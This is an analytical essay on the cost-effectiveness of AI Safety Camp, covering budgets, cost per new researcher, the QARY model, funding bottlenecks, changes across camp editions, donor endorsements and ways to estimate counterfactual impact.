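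The budgets were plans rather than past spending. In their appeal for AISC10, the organisers described a minimal camp for $58,000, with two organisers working for four months and no stipends, and a fuller one for $313,000, including $185,000 in stipends for 40 research leads and 120 team members. Arb divided the larger budget by only 100 participants. Using the 120 team members instead lowers the cost per new researcher from $30,000–60,000 to $26,000–52,000.

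Actual spending on AISC10 fell between the two plans. Ellen reported a total of $189,000: $110,000 for three organisers' salaries, $76,000 for stipends and $3,000 for software and reimbursements. Using Arb's participant count (100) and conversion rate, that comes to $19,000–38,000 per new researcher. For AISC12, AI Safety Camp asked for up to $126,000 for basic operating costs, which would come to $13,000–25,000 per new researcher at the same participant count and conversion rate.

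### Unpaid hours and later training

Participants pay for much of the camp with their own time, which Arb did not count. Suppose 100 people each work 100 hours, and an hour of their time is worth $25. That is a modest rate, since MATS was paying its fellows $30–50 an hour. The time is then worth

100 × 100 × $25 = $250,000

Shared among five to ten converts, this adds $25,000–50,000 each. A camp on the $60,000 budget would cost $31,000–62,000 per new researcher instead of $6,000–12,000. (On the larger budget, stipends already cover some of the time, so adding all of it would count that part twice.)

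Whether to include participants' time in the cost depends on what they would otherwise have done with it. AI safety loses nothing if they would have watched television, but if they would have studied the subject alone or joined another project, the field loses some of the 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work. The other 90 or so participants also get something from their time, even if they never become researchers.

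A convert usually needs more training after the camp, which also costs money. Arb's estimate for a researcher on a grant is $80,000 a year. At that rate, Jacques Thibodeau's year of independent research alone would have cost more than the highest of Arb's four estimates of the camp's cost per convert. However, dividing the whole budget by the number of converts gives no value to the camp's papers, its contacts and the careers it sped up.

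### What the next donation buys

Arb calculated the average cost, which is the total money divided by the number of converts. Someone deciding whether to add to a budget needs the marginal cost, which is the extra money divided by the extra converts it produces. The two can differ widely, as AI Safety Camp's fundraising appeal for AISC11 shows. The organisers said they could support 10 projects if they raised $15,000, 25 if they raised $40,000, 35 if they raised $70,000 and 40 if they raised $300,000. They also expected to have at least $21,000 left over from earlier camps.

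The table below includes that surplus in the first step. It assumes a conversion rate of 5–10% and four people per project, in line with the organisers' plan for over 150 people on 40 projects.

| Step | Extra money | Extra projects | Extra converts | Cost per extra convert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two organisers, no full programme | $36,000 | 10 | 2–4 | $9,000–18,000 |
| A full edition | $25,000 | 15 | 3–6 | $4,000–8,000 |
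| A third organiser | $30,000 | 10 | 2–4 | $7,500–15,000 |
| Stipends | $230,000 | 5 | 1–2 | $115,000–230,000 |
| **Whole camp** | **$321,000** | **40** | **8–16** | **$20,000–40,000** |

The camp's average cost per new researcher is close to Arb's range, but almost no single donation would produce new researchers at that cost, because funding organisers looks like a bargain while funding stipends looks very expensive.

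The organisers expect stipends to keep people committed and free them from side jobs, so stipends might raise the conversion rate on every project. To bring the cost of the last step down to $30,000 per convert, stipends would have to lead to about six more converts among the 160 participants, on top of those from the five extra projects. That would raise the conversion rate by about four percentage points, a large increase from 5–10%.

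### Push, pull and the Long-Term Future Fund

Holton and Yagudin compared the camp with other ways of getting people into the field, which they divided into push and pull. A push helps someone through a stage of becoming a researcher, for example by training them or paying their living costs while they study. A pull rewards people who have completed the stage, usually with a job. In early 2024 they estimated salaries at about $60,000 for a junior independent researcher and $200,000–300,000 for technical staff at private organisations, or up to $1 million, including shares, at OpenAI or Anthropic. They concluded that pulling someone in costs far more than pushing them through the camp.

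However, a salary also pays for a year of research, whereas the camp's $12,000–30,000 produces a new researcher whom someone still has to employ. In the discussion under the assessment, Ryan Kidd of MATS also objected that many MATS fellows had well-paid industry jobs, or could have had them, and took modest stipends because they wanted to work on AI safety. The work itself attracts such people, but they lack a way into the field.

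The closest comparison is with training grants from the LTFF. Arb calculated from the LTFF's grants database that "upskilling" grants paid an average of $53,000 a year. Even on the generous assumption that every year of training produced a researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field, Arb found that the camp cost about the same or less per new researcher.

Many such grants last less than a year, though, so the cost of a convert is really

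$53,000 × length of grant in years / share of grantees who are converts

If every six-month grant produced a convert, which nobody expects, the cost per convert would be $26,500, within Arb's range for the camp. It would be $53,000 if half the grantees were converts, and $265,000 if one in ten were, as in Arb's optimistic case for the camp. To match a cost of $30,000, nearly nine in ten would have to be converts. The camp is therefore probably a cheaper way to recruit people, although a grantee may be much closer to doing useful research by the end. Holton agreed with Kidd that programmes at different stages complement one another and that their costs per researcher can't be cleanly compared.

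According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the LTFF gave away $5–6 million a year up to 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026, so donors can no longer choose it. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now offers grants for people moving into AI safety full-time, generally starting at $20,000. If half the recipients were converts, each convert would cost at least $40,000.

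### A new researcher or another year of an existing one

Holton and Yagudin next asked whether a funder should pay an existing researcher about $80,000 for a year or create a new one for about $40,000. The $40,000 is above their headline range of $12,000–30,000, and they do not explain where it comes from. At the costs in that range, $80,000 would create about three to seven new researchers rather than two.

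The cost to the original funder depends largely on who pays the new researcher afterwards. If the same funder pays $80,000 for the first year of research, that year costs $120,000 in all. If a company or government pays, the research is "free" to the original funder, in Holton and Yagudin's word, but the employer might otherwise have spent the money on another safety researcher. Holton guessed that creating researchers was slightly better than giving established ones more money, but stressed that the answer depended heavily on one's views about the field.

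Kidd called the comparison a "false equivalence" because a funder can't support good independent researchers unless somebody has trained them. Kidd thought the field was short of training and mentoring rather than money, and that even excellent software engineers usually needed help to get started. Kidd believed that giving MATS's whole budget to the LTFF for more independent researchers would do substantially less good, and noted that many people with LTFF grants had enrolled in MATS. Linda Linsefors was less sure that mentoring was the main constraint, but said that if it was, funders should give more to MATS, the camp and similar programmes.

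A commenter who posts as Rocket corrected a different step. Holton and Yagudin had written that the value of supporting a new researcher depends on how much better the new project is than the next most valuable one. But a good new project displaces the least valuable project that would otherwise be funded. Suppose a funder can afford six projects, worth 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and a new researcher proposes another worth 10. The funder drops the project worth 5, so the gain is 5, rather than the 1 you would get by comparing the new project with the one worth 9. If the new project is worth 4, the funder rejects it and gains nothing.

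Holton agreed with the correction. It means a convert who needs a grant is valuable only to the extent that their work is better than the weakest work already being funded. Arb did not judge the quality of anyone's research, so it could not say how many converts did better work than that.

### Counting research years instead of people

Another commenter suggested comparing the camp with the programmes in a model that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published in July 2023. The model counts quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a machine-learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how AI systems perform on inputs designed to fool them.

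Other work counts for more or less. A professor's hour is worth ten of a scientist's, and an hour from an engineer or doctoral student is worth a tenth. For each participant, the model calculates

QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) k(t) dt

where s is the weight for the type of researcher and a is ability. The other terms change over the 60 years after the programme starts: h is the time spent on research, r the relevance of the topic, p productivity compared with its peak, d the discount for later work, and k the probability that the person is still working in AI. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

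The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* begins with a simple hypothetical example. A $200,000 programme takes ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a scientist and working for 58 years. The programme shifts their research from topics with a safety relevance of 0 to topics with a relevance of 1. Without discounting, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

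Holton, who had not yet read the model in full, tried a rough comparison for the camp. If a convert does ten QARYs and costs $30,000, the camp produces 333 QARYs per $1 million. Holton thought this was similar to the estimate for MLSS, a summer course that the Center for AI Safety had discontinued, but the model's estimate for MLSS is 19. Its estimate for undergraduate research stipends is 340, so Holton may have confused the two programmes.

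Joel Becker replied that 333 was far too high. At the model's 20% discount, even an endless career adds up to five QARYs at most for someone of average ability on a topic of relevance 1. The camp's alumni also include engineers, whose work counts for a tenth as much. Holton then reduced the ten years to 4.5, assumed that half the converts became scientists and ignored the rest:

333 × 0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 75

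Holton added that the true figure would be even lower, because newcomers take time to enter the field. A three-year delay multiplies the result by 0.8³, or about half, leaving roughly 38 QARYs per $1 million. With the same delay, but at $12,000 per researcher instead of $30,000, the result would be about 95.

| Programme | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---:|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | 4.7 |
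| MLSS | 19 |
| Funding a doctoral student for five years | 35 |
| AI Safety Camp, from Holton's revised assumptions | 38 |
| A student group at a leading university | 140 |
| Funding a scientist for one year | 170 |
| Undergraduate stipends | 340 |

The camp's position in this table means little. The scientist in the comparison has ten times the average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, while Holton gives the camp's converts a weight of 1 for both ability and relevance. If they worked on the scientist's topic, the camp's 38 would become 380 and it would rank first.

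### Which assumptions matter most

Starting from 38, the next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low case | High case | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Conversion rate | 5% | 10% (as above) | 19–38 |
| Years in research | 2 | 20 | 15–42 |
| Annual budget | $300,000 (as above) | $60,000 | 38–190 |
| Yearly discount | 30% | None | 19–167 |
| Type of researcher | All engineers | All scientists | 8–76 |
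| Relevance of topic | 0.1 | 10 | 4–380 |

Arb spent most of its effort estimating the conversion rate, but that rate matters less here than several assumptions Holton made in a forum comment, though it would matter more if the true rate were far outside 5–10%. The relevance of the research topics matters most. The Center for AI Safety acknowledges that choosing between two plausible views of which topics are relevant could change a programme's impact a thousandfold, and tracking alumni more carefully wouldn't settle which view is right.

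The assessment justifies the 20% discount on the grounds that new research subjects often grow exponentially at first. If a subject had started a year earlier, it might now have 20% more researchers, so early work is worth more. The assessment also treats a 30% discount as plausible. Others argue that the most useful safety research can't be done until there are more advanced models and better concepts. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year would estimate that the camp produces about 750 QARYs per $1 million, because a new researcher's later years would count for more.

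The model also gives no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so a camp team that campaigned successfully for a pause in AI development would earn no QARYs for it. The Center for AI Safety presents the model as a starting point for discussion, and many of the inputs are first guesses by the Center's staff and people who run such programmes.

### Whether the field is short of people or money

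Counting researchers or research years assumes that the field can use another researcher. Holton and Yagudin saw that many research questions had nobody funded to work on them, but they could not tell whether the field lacked researchers or money. If it lacks money, they wrote, more researchers won't advance it. A fund with $8 million can support 100 people at $80,000 each, and it will still support only 100 after the camp supplies another. By Rocket's reasoning, the field gains only the difference between the newcomer and the person who loses a grant.

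In early 2025, AI Safety Camp told donors that the bottlenecks had "shifted to salary funding and org management". This is credible because it weakened the organisers' own case. They still argued for keeping the camp going, because institutions might soon spend much more on AI risk and need new people, and because restarting a camp would cost more than maintaining one.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and the largest funder in the field, raised its commitments to technical safety, security and building the field from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and was on course for over $1 billion in 2026. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which gives these figures, reports more promising projects than people to work on them. Staff time is the main limit on its own grantmaking. Coefficient Giving's Luke Muehlhauser had argued in its *AI safety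 is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that most of the money philanthropists hoped to spend could not be spent until someone found and vetted projects.

Muehlhauser was trying to recruit grantmakers, and several readers were sceptical. One, who sometimes helps another fund choose grants, named five organisations that could usefully spend $10 million more. Muehlhauser answered that such groups might be waiting for staff to look at them, or might want money for worthwhile work that didn't meet Coefficient's standard. Another reader complained that programmes say they are desperate for people, then tell rejected applicants that they lack the funds to take everyone suitable.

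Both could be right, because money for large organisations does little for a newcomer who needs a small grant. In 2026, a new initiative called grantmaking.ai gave away $1 million, funding 33 of 581 applications. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got no money from it. But small grants were becoming easier to get elsewhere. Manifund reports that BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, nearly all of them that year.

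Experienced people are harder to find than beginners. For MATS, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Teichman concluded that organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise many promising juniors, even with funding to hire them, so they hired people who could already work alone. This supports what Kidd had said two years earlier, but Kidd helped edit the report, and MATS benefits if funders believe it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence, reaches a similar conclusion. It forecasts that 2,000–2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, a number that five or ten more beginners from the camp would hardly change.

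The organisations Teichman spoke to also expected to need fewer junior staff for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. That makes it risky to assume, as Holton did, that a new researcher will do ten years of research.

A low cost per new researcher matters most when money is scarce, but that is also when new researchers are least likely to find a salary. When more money is available, their prospects improve, but the low cost matters less because funders can afford more expensive programmes. For a large funder in 2026, the camp's main attraction may be that it takes little of senior researchers' time, since less experienced people lead most of its projects. New researchers who need close supervision after the camp will still have to compete for that time.

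## Whether results from early camps apply to later ones

Arb looked up people who had joined the camp between 2020 and 2022, but the organisers wanted money for camps in 2025 and later. By then the camp was several times larger, its project leaders were less established, and newcomers had more programmes to choose from. Arb's conversion rate is a good guide for donors only if these changes made little difference to what participants gain from the camp.

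Jan Kulveit, an alumnus of AISC2, objected in the discussion under Holton and Yagudin's assessment that the camps probably couldn't be assessed as a single program, because their format, structure, leadership and participants seemed so different. Sam Holton shared the concern. The earlier camps met in person, so where people lived affected who came, and AI safety was so niche that applicants were probably unusually committed. Holton therefore trusted the tracking of AISC4 to AISC6 more, since those camps were all online and had a more consistent format.

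This made the sample more uniform but no more like the camps donors were being asked to fund. Gavin Leech of Arb thought the assessment could have emphasised more that its main estimate "probably doesn't generalise". Holton was interested in repeating the analysis on a single large edition, where all participants had the same format and selection process, but Arb does not appear to have published such a study.

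The three camps in the sample differed considerably. AISC4 moved online in a hurry because of COVID, while AISC6 had established mentors. In a comment on AI Safety Camp's appeal for AISC11, Remmelt Ellen called AISC4 one of the two lowest-quality editions, along with AISC3, which Ellen ran while burned out. If AISC4 converted few people, Arb's average may be too low for a better-run camp. Holton and Yagudin don't say how many of the eight apparent converts came from each edition, though with so few people, only a very large difference would have been informative.

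### How the camp has grown

| Edition | Applications | Projects | Participants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AISC4 (2020) | – | – | 32 |
| AISC8 (2023) | – | 14 | 52 |
| AISC9 (2024) | about 245 | 26 | 130–159 |
| AISC10 (2025) | 405 | 32 | about 170 |
| AISC11 (2026) | – | 27 | – |

The organisers reported 130 participants in AISC9 when it began and 159 when it ended. The difference is probably mostly research leads, whom Arb left out of the 130. The organisers also reported that applications for AISC10 were up 65%, which implies about 245 applications for AISC9. The figure of 170 for AISC10 is a count of the names in AI Safety Camp's list of that edition's outputs. It includes leads, includes a few people twice because they were on two teams, and may miss some teams. The typical team had five members, but one had 23.

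If each of the 405 applications came from a different person, AISC10 took about two in five applicants, while AISC9 took more than half. Leech remembered an admission rate of 80% in 2018. A lead with many applicants can choose those with the most experience, who are more likely to become researchers but also more likely to have done so without the camp. The later camps may therefore make less difference to each participant than the early ones did, even if their alumni are more successful.

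AISC11 was smaller than the organisers had hoped. They had planned for up to 40 projects, but Ellen raised only $45,115 of the $300,000 goal on the crowdfunding site Manifund. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* lists 27 public projects.

The mix of projects was changing too. AISC9 and AISC10 each had about five projects on stopping or pausing AI. AI Safety Camp wrote on an undated donation page, apparently before AISC11, that the number was doubling to 10. If all 10 were among AISC11's 27 public projects, they made up more than a third of that camp, compared with about a sixth of AISC10. Arb identified converts by their publications, so its method could miss full-time campaigners. The measured conversion rate could therefore fall even if the camp was bringing just as many people into AI safety work.

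### A funder who judged the projects directly

Oliver Habryka did not rely on the camp's record when considering a grant for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Habryka explained in the discussion under Remmelt and Linsefors that the assessment was mostly of the proposed leads and their teams. Habryka thought this was for the 2023 online camp, which would be AISC8.

Habryka found almost none of the leads or research directions exciting, and thought the leads were markedly worse than in past years. He gave their quality more weight because the camp was planning to depend more on its leads. He considered funding only the promising teams but found too few of them, and recommended against a grant.

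Habryka still felt good about the LTFF's grants to earlier camps, but was not comfortable using their results to predict later ones because the leads and plans had, in Habryka's view, changed too much. Arb's assessment seemed to Habryka to make this kind of prediction, which forecasters call an outside view. It means expecting the next case to turn out much like similar past ones, and it works badly if the next case isn't similar.

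Reviewing the proposals has the advantage that they describe the camp the money would pay for, but the result depends on one person's opinion of research that hasn't happened yet. Habryka did not name the promising teams or explain what was wrong with the others, so nobody can check whether the promising ones did better. Part of the disagreement was about which work is worth doing. According to Ellen, Habryka had said earlier that most of the projects, and the camp's area on preventing uncontrollable AI, were not of much interest.

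Habryka expected a few strong teams and many weak ones, and AISC8's later record is compatible with that. But a funder who declined to support the camp could have missed a strong team. One of the edition's 14 projects became AI Standards Lab, which attracted more grant money than any other project on the organisers' list. Habryka may even have picked out this team as promising. If the value of research is as heavy-tailed as Thomas Kwa argued, one such team might justify the whole edition.

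Lucius Bushnaq had a better impression of the new projects. After a brief look at the plans for AISC9, Bushnaq thought they were no worse on average than those at AISC6, which surprised Bushnaq because AISC6 had established mentors. Bushnaq also believed AISC6 was the only past camp with many such mentors, so whatever had made the other camps work might still be present. Bushnaq had not paid much attention to AISC8, the edition Habryka seems to have assessed, so both may be right.

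Linda Linsefors suggested several possible explanations for Habryka's change of mind in the discussion under AI Safety Camp's appeal for AISC11. The new structure might have led Habryka to focus on the projects, that edition might have had fewer projects to Habryka's taste, or the new format might really produce less exciting ones. She also noted that Habryka turned against funding the camp when money for AI safety fell sharply. She stressed that Habryka's view was one person's opinion, and that people in AI safety are often unexcited by most of what others in the field do. She expected them to disagree a great deal about which of the camp's projects were useful.

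How much this weakens Habryka's verdict depends on how far reviewers' opinions overlap. Suppose five reviewers each like 15% of the projects. If they all like the same ones, only 15% of the camp looks promising to anybody. If their tastes are unrelated, the share that at least one of them likes is

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%

The organisers could find out which is closer to the truth by asking several people to rate the same proposals, but no such ratings appear to be public. Wide disagreement would make it riskier to rely on any single reviewer, including the organisers, but it would not show that the projects are good.

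### The case for a low bar

Kwa suggested that the best people now go to MATS or straight to the leading companies. Linsefors accepted that the camp's participants are less talented on average. But in her reply under Remmelt and Linsefors, she argued that anyone who thinks only programmes like MATS are worth running has to believe both that only the most talented people matter and that selective programmes never reject anyone worth accepting. She suspected that the first belief was wrong and thought it was "kind of insane" to hold the second.

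Her evidence was that some participants later get into MATS. This shows that the camp reaches some able people early, but some of them may never have applied to MATS before, and others may have been good enough only after the camp. Tristan Williams, who led a team in 2024, probably lacked the experience to lead a project at SPAR, another part-time research programme, and was grateful that the camp had judged the application largely on its idea.

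Linsefors addressed Habryka's concern about who leads the newcomers separately from the argument for admitting more of them. A lead has to propose, plan and run a project, which she considered much easier than being a general mentor. Leads must also take an active part in the work, which she thought largely made up for their inexperience. She also thought many participants would learn faster on a mediocre project than on their own.

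Chris Leong, who has been a participant and a lead, would like the organisers to filter projects more. Leong thought that expecting newcomers to judge which directions were worth pursuing was asking too much, and that they would learn to think about impact if every project had a strong account of how it would help. Linsefors replied that the organisers already require each project to have an account that makes sense. For AISC12, AI Safety Camp plans to examine each project's assumptions more rigorously. If that improves the projects, results from AISC9 and AISC10 will be a poor guide to AISC12 as well.

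The people choosing the projects have also changed. Kwa doubted Ellen's judgement of research because Ellen had shared another writer's arguments that AGI can't be made safe, and Kwa thought those arguments were very probably unsound. Bushnaq had also found Ellen's technical posts cranky during AISC6, but still thought that camp was fantastic. Another reader became less worried after learning that Linsefors was responsible for most of the projects. But Linsefors was tired of organising and stepped down after AISC10, so this reassurance doesn't apply to AISC11. Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher, now coordinates the technical projects.

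### What the later editions have produced so far

AISC9 produced one paper for every 40 participants, about the same rate as AISC4 to AISC6, the camps on which Arb based its estimate. The first two camps had a stronger record, but Arb's estimate doesn't include them. The organisers' spreadsheet lists two papers from AISC4 to AISC6, one on goal misgeneralization and one on a survey about AI values. A third, on agents with several objectives, is listed under AISC7 but seems to come from a project that began at AISC5. Those three camps had about 100 participants in total, which gives one paper for every 34 to 50 people, depending on whether the third paper is counted. AISC9's participants had less time to finish their papers before the organisers listed them, and two of its four papers were still under review at that point.

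Follow-on grants don't show a decline either, at least when measured at a similar point after each camp. Roughly half a year after AISC8, the organisers listed $10,000 in grants to its projects. About nine months after AISC9, they listed $20,000, half of it for Linsefors's unconference. These early totals are poor predictors of later funding, since the AISC8 total had reached $594,000 a year later. The organisers have not published a later itemised total for AISC9, so it is unclear whether any of its projects had similar success.

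Jobs are harder to compare because the organisers don't say which edition each person attended. Their list grew from 22 jobs to 29 in the year or so between the appeals for AISC10 and AISC11, compared with an average of fewer than four new jobs a year over the previous six years. But the camp had many more alumni by then, and some of the seven new jobs probably went to people from early editions.

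AISC10 ended in April 2025, and by September at least three of its teams had written or submitted a paper. One team tested whether linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could detect deception. The probes did about as well as asking another language model to judge, and the team submitted the work to a workshop after only six weeks. At least one of the newer leads is well known. Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, led another team, and two of its members became co-authors of a paper of his.

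Other projects had less to show. The team of 23, which studied how models predict sequences of numbers, had only preliminary results. A team comparing brain signals with activity inside a language model found small correlations that needed more experiments to confirm. Some projects had aims that can't be measured by counting papers. The Stop AI team handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months and talked to thousands of people.

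A count of papers leaves out progress like Benjamin Kolb's. Kolb was a beginner on the AISC8 soft optimization team, and by AISC10 was leading a team that tested the theory in experiments. The team studied quantilization, in which an AI system picks at random from the better options that a cautious reference policy might choose, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In both experiments, the team's versions of quantilization did better than the usual method, which penalises the system for straying from the reference policy.

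At least five other AISC10 leads had taken part in earlier editions: Leong, Marcel Mir, Sohaib Imran, Łukasz Bartoszcze and Roland Pihlakas. The camp is training some of its own leads, as Ryan Kidd thought it might, but returning to lead a project there is weaker evidence of ability than leading research elsewhere.

Erik Leklem, an AISC11 participant, commented on AI Safety Camp's appeal for AISC12 that he was moving from US government work on national security and AI governance to full-time work in AI safety, and that the camp had been a big part of "further activating" this. Leklem was evidently interested already, so the camp may have sped up the move rather than caused it. Leklem was also donating to the camp at the time. Work on the project was still under way, so it is too early to know how the move turned out.

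Nobody appears to have repeated Arb's tracking for a later edition. AISC9 ended in April 2024, so its participants have now had longer to publish than those from AISC6 had when Arb looked them up. At Arb's rate of 7.9%, AISC9's 130 team members would include about ten apparent converts. But that rate is based on just eight people, so a fall would be clearly more than chance only if an assessor found at most two or three, and even a careful repeat could miss a halving of the rate.

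### What endorsements add

The organisers' appeals for AISC11 and AISC12 both quote Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. Mowshowitz calls the camp the gold standard "by all accounts", adds that "everyone says they are great", and would start there if backing a programme that brings people into the field. The AISC11 appeal dates these words to November 2024, and the AISC12 appeal dates them to November 2025. Mowshowitz may have repeated them, but they include no information about what happened at the camp between those dates.

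These endorsements also mostly reflect the camp's reputation. Mowshowitz likes the format himself, but the "everyone" he cites presumably includes many of the alumni whose praise donors can already read in the comments. Austin Chen gave to AISC11 mostly because of what other people had written. Jay Bailey, who also supported the camp, had noticed that many people entered the field through it, but based the case for funding it largely on "vibes".

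Suppose one well-informed opinion doubles the odds that the camp is good. Five such opinions, formed independently, would multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32. If four of the five people were repeating the first, the odds would only double. A reputation also takes years to build, so much of the praise in 2025 probably concerns people who attended before 2023.

Chen was puzzled that other donors weren't more enthusiastic, and wondered whether the camp's quality had dropped, as Habryka claimed. Bushnaq remembered a similar response to the previous appeal, when alumni gave glowing reviews but donors hesitated because the usual funders had declined. Bushnaq thought those funders had repeatedly misjudged the camp. That criticism doesn't fit Habryka very well, since the LTFF had supported earlier camps and Habryka was happy with those grants.

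The Survival and Flourishing Fund provides somewhat better evidence because it has funded the later camps. Grantmakers working with the fund gave AISC10 $30,000, and one of them was "a big believer in this project". The fund did not make a main grant, explaining that it had about 100 projects to consider and that money was tight. For AISC12 it offered to match donations until the end of March 2026, with up to $90,000 available at one point. Even so, AI Safety Camp's Manifund appeal had raised nothing by late January, six weeks before it closed.

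## How the counterfactual could be estimated better

Endorsements don't show how many alumni would have entered AI safety without the camp, and other programmes have published little evidence on this question. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programmes, reviewed the public evidence from 17 of them, including the camp. None had compared its participants with people who did not take part, and those that discussed the counterfactual had only asked participants about it. Thomas-Walters also found that only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

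In the discussion that followed, Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested that the camp had done so because it was struggling to raise money, a reason that richer programmes lacked. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had never published the results. Large funders may therefore know more than is public.

### What other programmes have measured

BlueDot Impact compared people's careers with the plans they had before its 2022 online course on AI alignment. Applicants described their experience and career plans, and BlueDot offered places to 342 of the 450. It judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 it surveyed the 342 and searched for them online, and found 123 working in the field more or less full-time, 105 more than in 2022. Of those 105, 85 had said in 2022 that they wanted such a career. The other 20 had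 planned something else or had no plans, and BlueDot credits the course with bringing them into the field.

That is 5.8% of the people who got an offer, which happens to fall within Arb's range for the camp. BlueDot's method has an advantage over Arb's because nobody had to guess afterwards what participants had intended. But ChatGPT came out between the application form and the survey, so some of the 20 might have become interested in AI safety without any course. BlueDot also kept poor attendance records in 2022, so some of the 20 may have missed much of the course. On the other hand, applicants to a course on AI safety have a reason to claim an interest in it, so some of the 85 may have been less committed than they sounded.

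BlueDot had no comparison group, although it had turned down 108 people. If it had looked them up too, it could have seen how many of those who hadn't planned a career in AI safety started one anyway.

MATS relied on its alumni's own judgement. In 2024, 72 people from its first four programmes answered a survey, a response rate of 46%, and 78% of them were working on AI alignment. The true share among all alumni could range from about 36%, if none of the non-respondents were in the field, to about 90%, if all of them were. MATS also asked about publications, and 78% said theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could mean a one-in-ten chance.

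The survey had no comparison group either. Thomas-Walters thought its most significant finding was that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, because people that motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but they may also have been willing to go unpaid because they expected the programme to help them a lot. MATS also asked alumni whether it had made anything worse for them, whereas Arb had assumed that the camp had not. One person replied that MATS had made them feel out of place in AI safety and had slowed their involvement.

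After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported what participants might have done that winter instead. Participants could choose more than one answer. About 24% chose independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% chose a job at a technology company outside alignment. These answers help to describe what participants might have done for a few months, but not where their careers would have gone.

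MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025, still without a comparison group, and got 123 replies. Respondents most often credited the programme with improving their skills (32 people) or strengthening their CVs (30). *Where do MATS alumni go?* recommends treating the survey as evidence about the upper limit of MATS's impact.

The largest dataset comes from outside the programmes. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS but not the camp, and estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety. Clay produced the figure quickly, using AI tools and no formal definition of AI safety work, and warned readers to treat it as a rough indication. The dataset includes only people who mention their fellowship online, and people who have left the field have less reason to do so. The fellowships also choose people who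 are nearly ready for a job in AI safety, so without a comparison group, the figure doesn't show how many of these careers the fellowships changed.

### Following people who did not get in

The camp turned away about 240 people from AISC10. An assessor could look up both these people and the participants 18 months later, as Arb did for participants alone. The person judging the careers should not know who attended, because knowing that someone is an alumnus makes it easy to see a change of direction in their career. Thomas-Walters points out that a programme can't simply reuse application data for a study, and recommends asking future applicants for permission on the form.

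Rejected applicants make a better comparison group than people who never applied, but they also differ from participants. In the earlier invented example, 30 of 100 participants become researchers, 24 of those 30 would have done so anyway, and 10 of 100 non-applicants do. Among 100 rejected applicants, the number would probably be between 10 and 24, because they cared enough to apply but project leads preferred other people. If it is 18, the camp would appear to have added 12 researchers, twice the true figure of 6.

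An assessor could reduce the error by comparing people with similar experience and plans. Some error would remain, because leads may choose people for qualities that don't appear on the form, such as how they come across in conversation.

Some rejected applicants will also try again or join another programme. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers*, about 26% of applicants for its summer 2026 programme had applied before. If many people the camp rejects join similar programmes, the comparison will show how much better the camp is than those programmes, rather than how much better it is than no training. This may be more useful to a donor, since those programmes would still exist if the camp closed.

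### Comparing people on either side of the admission line

Applicants who were barely admitted probably resemble those who were barely rejected. An assessor can therefore plot later outcomes against application scores and look for a sudden jump at the admission cutoff. If there is one, the programme probably caused it. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff works best when the scores are not very precise, so that luck largely decides who gets in. MATS (2026) has evidence that its own selection works this way. Depending on the cohort, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the people they took on. A coding test helped to predict who would get in, but not how highly their mentors would rate them. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put another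 63 people on a waiting list, and those people could serve as a comparison group.

In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren applied this method to all applications for postdoctoral fellowships and standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. Winning either led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 20% for the fellows and 7% for the more established researchers. They suggest that the effect was small partly because people who were refused an NIH grant found money elsewhere. A simpler statistical comparison of winners and losers gave much the same answer, so comparing participants with all rejected applicants may sometimes be good enough.

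A later study, *Postdoctoral Fellowships and Career Choice in Science* (NBER, 2018) by Misty Heggeness and colleagues, looked at careers instead of papers. It found that NIH fellowships increased the number of postdoctoral researchers who went on to win an NIH grant. This outcome is closer to what the camp's donors want to know, since winning a grant is one sign that somebody has stayed in research.

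AI Safety Camp would have to change its selection process to use this design. Each lead chooses a team, so an edition has about 30 separate cutoffs and no common score. The organisers could ask leads to rank their applicants before choosing. An assessor could then compare the last person admitted to each team with the first person rejected, which would give about 30 pairs per edition. Some pairs would be unusable, because the rejected person may have joined another team. The leads would also have to stick to their rankings. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, which used data on an NIH fellowship, reports that the method suits many funding schemes poorly and recommends caution. NIH staff could use their discretion as well as the reviewers' scores.

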